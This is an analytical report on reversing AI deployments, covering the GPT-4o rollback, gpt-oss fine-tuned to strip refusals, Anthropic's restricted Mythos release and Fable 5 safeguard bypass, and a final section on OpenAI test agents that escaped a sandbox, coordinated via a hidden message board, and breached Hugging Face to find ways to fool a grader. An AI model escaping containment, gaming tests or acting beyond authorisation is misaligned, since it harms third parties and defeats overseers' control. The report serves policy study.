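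Rollback is therefore a good safety tool when a fault is new and easy to notice. Sudden, absurd flattery was both, and OpenAI identified it within a weekend. Emotional dependence builds up slowly and may feel like friendship to the user, so a company can't rely on users to complain about it. OpenAI had no older version of GPT-4o that it knew to be safe in this respect. It eventually addressed the problem by building better successors and testing them for problems that GPT-4o's users had revealed. This is some of the best evidence that deploying one model can make the next one safer.

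The people who revealed those problems had not volunteered to test anything. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, though not all of them will have used GPT-4o that weekend. If one in 100,000 of those weekly users had acted on dangerous encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI could restore the old model for all users by Tuesday, but it could not take back advice that someone had already followed. It told the Nelson family that the version Sam used is no longer available, which matters for future users but does not help Sam.

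## gpt-oss, a release that cannot be recalled

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download the models, run them privately, alter them and pass on copies, so OpenAI can never withdraw them. Fourteen weeks earlier, it could withdraw its GPT-4o update because that model ran only on OpenAI's own servers.

Open-weight release is the most extreme form of deployment because, as with GPT-2, the developer can't undo it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also can't repair the safeguards when someone gets around them. OpenAI can publish a better version of gpt-oss, but it can't make anyone switch. Every copy comes with the refusals OpenAI trained into the model, but anyone who has a copy can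 train them away.

OpenAI had several reasons for accepting this. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that the company no longer wanted to be on the "wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also mentions smaller organisations and poorer countries that can't afford closed models. The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

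OpenAI kept its most capable models closed. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, roughly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models. GPT-5 came out two days later, and Epoch AI scores it at 150 on a general index of capability, compared with about 141 for gpt-oss-120b.

### Training the model to be dangerous

OpenAI couldn't correct the release afterwards, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous someone else could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore did what an attacker might do and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and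 cybersecurity. They tested the resulting versions and kept them private.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had real expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version, with web access, on specialist biology material, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

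OpenAI's internal rules on severe risks set a level called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared their versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

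On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, though on most tests at least one other open model scored close to even the unaltered gpt-oss. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Extra training barely improved its cybersecurity results, which stayed below o3's. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High, and the company released it.

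The comparison with other open models probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. In biology o3 was close to the High level, so a model about as capable was not far below it either. OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level.

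### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method before the release. One of them, the nonprofit METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and described its part in the review that October (METR, 2025). OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

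METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned a test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. This test was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI replaced an earlier version of the test that had overestimated the models, and added training data on this skill. It also reported refusals separately from failures of ability, and described its hypothetical attacker more clearly. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

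These were improvements, because each made the test harder to pass by accident or easier to check. But OpenAI never published the scores at which it would have called the model High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, without revealing them. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not which score would have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and said its conclusions had not changed.

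OpenAI's instructions excluded accidents, as well as attackers with more resources than the imaginary one. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the resulting model, which an attacker could then use as a free starting point.

### One estimate for copies that last

Even a flawless test before release would only measure what attackers could do with the methods of that month. Let C(t) be the greatest harmful ability that anyone can get out of the weights t months after release, using the tools, data and money available by then. The developer wants to know

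lifetime worst case = the maximum of C(t) over all t ≥ 0

but it can only estimate C(0). Old methods remain available when people invent new ones, so C(t) can rise but not fall. The estimate is therefore a lower bound. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this for its hacking results, which better software around the model could improve substantially. A developer can repeat the test on a closed model six months later and withdraw it if the answer has changed. It can repeat the test on an open model too, but then all it can do is warn people.

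Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them, a limit that may not last. That many failures would deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system, but in private the main obstacle is cost, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Many of the model's failures were also general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and better software might well help with those.

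Still, newer open models can make an old one irrelevant before anyone finds out how dangerous it could be made. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above gpt-oss-120b. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to spend millions improving gpt-oss. In hindsight, OpenAI's decision looks reasonable, partly because other developers overtook the model quickly.

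The greater danger comes from whichever open model first crosses a serious threshold, and a series of small improvements can produce that model. If ten developers in turn each release an open model 2 points better than the last, the best open model improves by 20 points, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider how dangerous a model is in itself, as well as how much danger it adds beyond existing open models.

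A year later, open models had become much better at hacking. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that China's Z.ai released in August 2026, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it refused none and completed three at least once. OpenAI had used different simulated networks, on which every model it tested failed, so the results don't measure the improvement exactly. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened the model's refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in this finding, but OpenAI had found the same with its own open model.

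### The case for releasing weights anyway

Supporters of open weights think a release is valuable partly because it cannot be recalled. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on the developer being unable to change or retire it. Nobody can withdraw gpt-oss from the people who depend on it the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Independent researchers also need weights. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's written reasoning, so that outsiders could study how to detect misbehavior by reading that reasoning. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety faults. Their findings can make a successor safer, though they can't repair the copies already in use.

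Competition is another benefit. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found in a report that performance similar to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) three years ago and about $0.40 in 2026. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

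Users have less practical control over the largest open models, which need far more hardware than gpt-oss. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. These hardware requirements also deter casual misusers, but they don't stop anyone who can rent the chips.

Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

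OpenAI relied most on the argument that similar models were already available, as it had when it released the full GPT-2. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was testing gpt-oss, which strengthened the argument. This is a good argument for a developer that follows others, but it can't justify releasing a model more capable than any open model already available. Most of the benefits of an open release don't require the most capable model, because researchers can study a slightly less capable one and many businesses can use it.

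### How much time holding back a model buys

A developer that keeps a powerful model private can delay public access to its abilities only until someone else offers them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

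Other estimates differ by date and subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own, including Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Date | Subject | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
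| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The short estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, even by accident. However, AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. AISI warned in July that this narrowing didn't show whether open models would match the large jump Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. About four months after that jump, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on some of Anthropic's exploit-writing tests.

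Suppose a developer finishes a model today and plans to hold it back for h months. An open model with the same abilities will appear in L months, and a competitor will sell a closed one in R months. The delay before the public gets those abilities is

time bought = the smallest of h, L and R

If L is 5 and R is 7, holding the model back for eight months gains only five. L is usually longer than the published lags, because Raschka and the others count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have had it for months by then. Holding a model back can also make L longer, since other developers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

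A delay of three to seven months is worth having if someone uses it. That may be enough time to repair known flaws in widely used software, which is why Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. It is probably too short for hospitals and small companies to replace old systems, or for a developer to work out how to control much stronger successors.

Closed developers also don't make the eventual open model safer by holding back their own. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the scheme didn't yet cover open models. An American company could therefore hold back a closed model for review while another developer published the weights of a similar one without any review.

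## Claude Mythos and Fable 5, from restricted release to shutdown and return

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use its lead over other developers by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that could repair important software. Two months later it released a successor to the public with strong safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off the successor for everyone.

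| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to selected partners only |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for all customers |
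| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than Anthropic's other models. The company worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to review a model's behavior before most staff could use it, and Mythos passed. In the system card, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

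On 7 April, six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction.

Anthropic instead set up a programme for defenders, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

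The argument for a limited release is that defenders need a head start on attackers. Both would use such a model to find flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to write a patch for each flaw, check that it doesn't break anything and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker will often finish first.

The programmer Simon Willison found this convincing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A limited release can be good policy even though a company gains publicity from announcing that its product is too powerful to sell. Whether it is good policy depends on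 what defenders do with the head start.

### A race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the argument for a head start as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first, choosing W, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. If W is 0, the lab releases the model to both sides at once. It can also withhold the model from both for the whole 48-week game.

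The defender and the attacker then race over one to three software flaws. Each week, each of them attempts one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. A better model makes each step more likely to succeed. If a step has a chance κ of succeeding in any week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

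average time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

Shipping a tested patch takes one week and always succeeds. About 11% of users then install it each week, so everyone is protected after nine weeks. This rate is based on an industry average of 63 days for fixing flaws. In each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage equals the share of users who don't yet have the patch.

Nobody has measured these chances directly. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them from benchmark results. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average was a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. The defender had a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. For a single flaw, and ignoring the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch, the panel's estimates imply these average times:

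| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

Better models speed up both the defender and the attacker, but they speed up the attacker more. With GPT-4o, the defender on average ships a patch before the attacker is ready, but with Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch. If the defender gets a head start, the patch ships first again.

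The results of the full game are similar. When both sides always had the newest model, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare, which is mostly the damage counted as a negative number, barely changed, from −13.8 to −13.2. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, welfare improved to −9.5.

Delay also has a cost. The lab's payoff is

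U(W) = D(W) − c × W

where D is the defender's welfare and c is the cost of each week's delay, set at 0.05. With two flaws, the best choice for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cost 1.2 in delay, for a net gain of about 2.3. It also cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides for all 48 weeks would cost 2.4 and leave the defender with the old model.

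### Which assumptions drive the result

Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates 150 times for each of four model releases. Some head start was the best choice in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in 80 to 87% for the three earlier releases. The case for a head start is therefore fairly robust within the game, but the panel's five experts were all the same language model and may have made the same mistakes.

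The figure of 168 days is much less reliable. With one flaw instead of two, the best window fell to 84 days, and the real partners were dealing with thousands of flaws. The researchers had no data on the losses from delay, so they picked a value from the range in which the length of the window is a real choice. A higher value would shorten the best window.

The paper's most important assumption is that the attacker stays one model behind until the lab chooses to end that gap. This requires that nobody leaks the newer model and no other company releases a similar one. The paper leaves competition between labs to future work, but in practice a competitor's release may end the head start before the lab chooses to.

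The game also assumes that a public release gives attackers everything the model can do, so it can't compare a head start with what Anthropic tried next, the public release of a model whose safeguards block most hacking. Its defender goes straight from finding a flaw to writing a patch, whereas in reality someone first has to confirm that the flaw exists and report it to the software's maintainers.

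The damage in the game depended more on how quickly the defender could write and test patches than on any of the attacker's abilities. So extra staff to test patches might protect people as much as extra weeks of exclusive access would.

### What the partners fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The update gives no total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual.

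More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By the same date it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

Patching was still slow in the autumn. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in 680 projects by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. The patch rate for real flaws is probably a bit higher, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some will be false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

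Mythos Preview and other Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, most of which had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the process.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the results about five months into the project. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed public ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thinks AI is very useful for finding flaws, but the claim of "thousands of serious flaws" is weaker if it relies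 on Claude's own ratings.

Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before it is patched helps attackers. But outsiders can't check the partners' 10,000 findings, which make up most of the project's claimed success.

Customers of Claude Security, a tool that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. For getting flaws patched, control of the code may therefore matter more than access to the best model. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

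### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing's partners had 63 days between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, and some had several weeks of use before the announcement. The game coincidentally also allows 63 days for one finished patch to reach every user. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, so its release didn't necessarily end the partners' head start, but other companies were also catching up.

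OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. When Anthropic later examined the flaws that led to the June shutdown, it found that GPT-5.5 could identify them as well as Fable 5 could. So some of the ability Anthropic was restricting was publicly available within weeks. But much weaker models could find those flaws too, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on difficult attacks. In late May, Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview better than public models at finding and exploiting the most sophisticated flaws.

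GPT-5.6 is a better comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 93 days after the Glasswing announcement, which is little more than half of the game's recommended 168 days. OpenAI had also added safeguards, so attackers didn't get all of Sol's abilities.

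Anthropic was investigating reports that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a supplier's systems, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. Each organisation added to a limited release broadens the defence but also gives attackers another possible route to the model.

Anthropic has since made the head start permanent. From October 2026, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access that block fewer requests than ordinary customers' access does. This makes sense if defenders will always need abilities that are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Holding back the full model also widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public can use.

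### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The safeguards may have become strong enough in those 18 days, but outsiders had little time to check.

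Fable 5 relied mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. If one detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as a safety margin, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

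Testers outside the company spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities, and didn't find one. But AISI made progress towards one during a brief test. This is the most worrying result in the announcement, because a determined attacker would have much longer. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak. It wanted to make serious ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch them in time, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect them.

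### The order of 12 June

The government acted before anyone had found a universal jailbreak, though researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had reported a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the country.

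The government relied on export controls, which let it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic would need a licence "for the export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models, Axios reported, according to 9to5Mac. The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

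Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a clear and fair process.

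Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with older models and found that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

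Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. But if the comparison is right, the order removed almost no danger, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online. The government's best defence is that it couldn't be sure of this on 12 June. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos could do, each extra day online might have given attackers exploits that nobody could take back, whereas officials could end a pause at any time. The government hasn't published a comparison with older models from before the order, which would make its decision much easier to judge.

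Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need and how easily others could discover them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would help both sides, though the companies drafting it would be grading weaknesses in products they make or sell.

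### What Anthropic gave up to get the models back

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The company said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

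The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers therefore got back a slightly worse product, and the added protection is against something that older models would do anyway, according to Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic also made promises that went far beyond this bypass. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for government testing. Officials dropped the licence requirement after the company made security promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Some of these promises may well make later releases safer. But Anthropic negotiated them while its best products were offline, so the order gave the government a lot of bargaining power, whether or not officials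 intended that. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### The government's request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to limit the launch. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or that the launch would include only about 20 partners, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

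OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Glasswing had also kept Anthropic's best model from most defenders, and OpenAI limited a special version of GPT-5.5 for security work to vetted teams. So OpenAI's complaint is more convincing as an objection to the government choosing the customers than to limited release.

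OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order from early June had asked agencies to create a scheme in which companies could choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government's order took Fable 5 offline, and a company in that position might reasonably doubt that it could refuse.

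The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The limited phase lasted 13 days. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes were real improvements, the delay was probably worth it. The delay was also much less disruptive than the Fable 5 shutdown, because few customers had started to rely on GPT-5.6. Both cases depended on officials' judgment because there were no binding standards for releasing such models.

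### Off in a day, back in nineteen

The shutdown showed that a deployment can be reversed quickly. Anthropic began removing access the day it received the order, much faster than OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, but restoring Fable 5 took 19 days. A government that knows it can stop a model within hours may be tempted to act on weak evidence without considering how long it will take to restore access.

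Anyone who had built a working exploit with Fable 5 during its three days on the market would still have had the exploit after the shutdown, though Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to harm.

Much of the harm from the shutdown fell on customers, who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic had promised many subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge, but they got less than four days before the shutdown. Afterwards it gave them another week with a limit on use. Security teams also lost Mythos 5, which they were meant to use to protect everyone else. They could probably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many partners, including foreign ones.

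Anthropic had a good replacement for Fable 5, which limited the damage. Claude Opus 4.8 was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, so most customers could switch to it with little preparation. Customers had also had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5. The order would have hurt them much more a year after release, once companies had built their products around the model.

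Using two American suppliers protects a customer against a fault at one of them, but less against a decision by the US government. A company that also used OpenAI's models could have switched to GPT-5.5 in June, but not to GPT-5.6, because the government was limiting that as well. Foreign customers have even less protection, since the order was aimed at foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and a similar order in the future would cut off only foreigners. An open-weight model would be safe from a shutdown of this kind, but the best ones are months behind.

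## The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI models still in testing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage had no customers, and OpenAI had never planned to release it. Anthropic had protected the public from Mythos and Fable 5 by choosing who could use them and adding safeguards to the product, but neither method can contain a model that escapes during its developer's tests.

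### How a hacking test became a real attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. To find the limit of its models' abilities, it switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Thousands of copies of the models worked on the tasks as separate agents, and OpenAI gave them no way to communicate.

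The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR with a researcher from Redwood Research. It attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the tests were running. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

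On 8 July, agents escaped the sandbox through unknown flaws in the software that supplied them with programs. They also used that software to leave notes for one another, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 10 July, one agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents helped break into the company's internal systems.

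The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. The agents had found other ways to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

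Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for its cloud and messaging systems. Agents running Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) also found that agents had used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

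### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents doing the same during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software they were using, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

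Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July incident had not understood the importance of the message board. The first warning may have looked like a curiosity, but OpenAI's response to the third is harder to excuse, because the company restarted the tests within two days despite knowing that agents had seized a system outside their task.

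Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards after doing so. One agent got into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training.

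### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the breach three days later and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. The safeguards on released models therefore hindered the investigation of an attack by models running with reduced safeguards.

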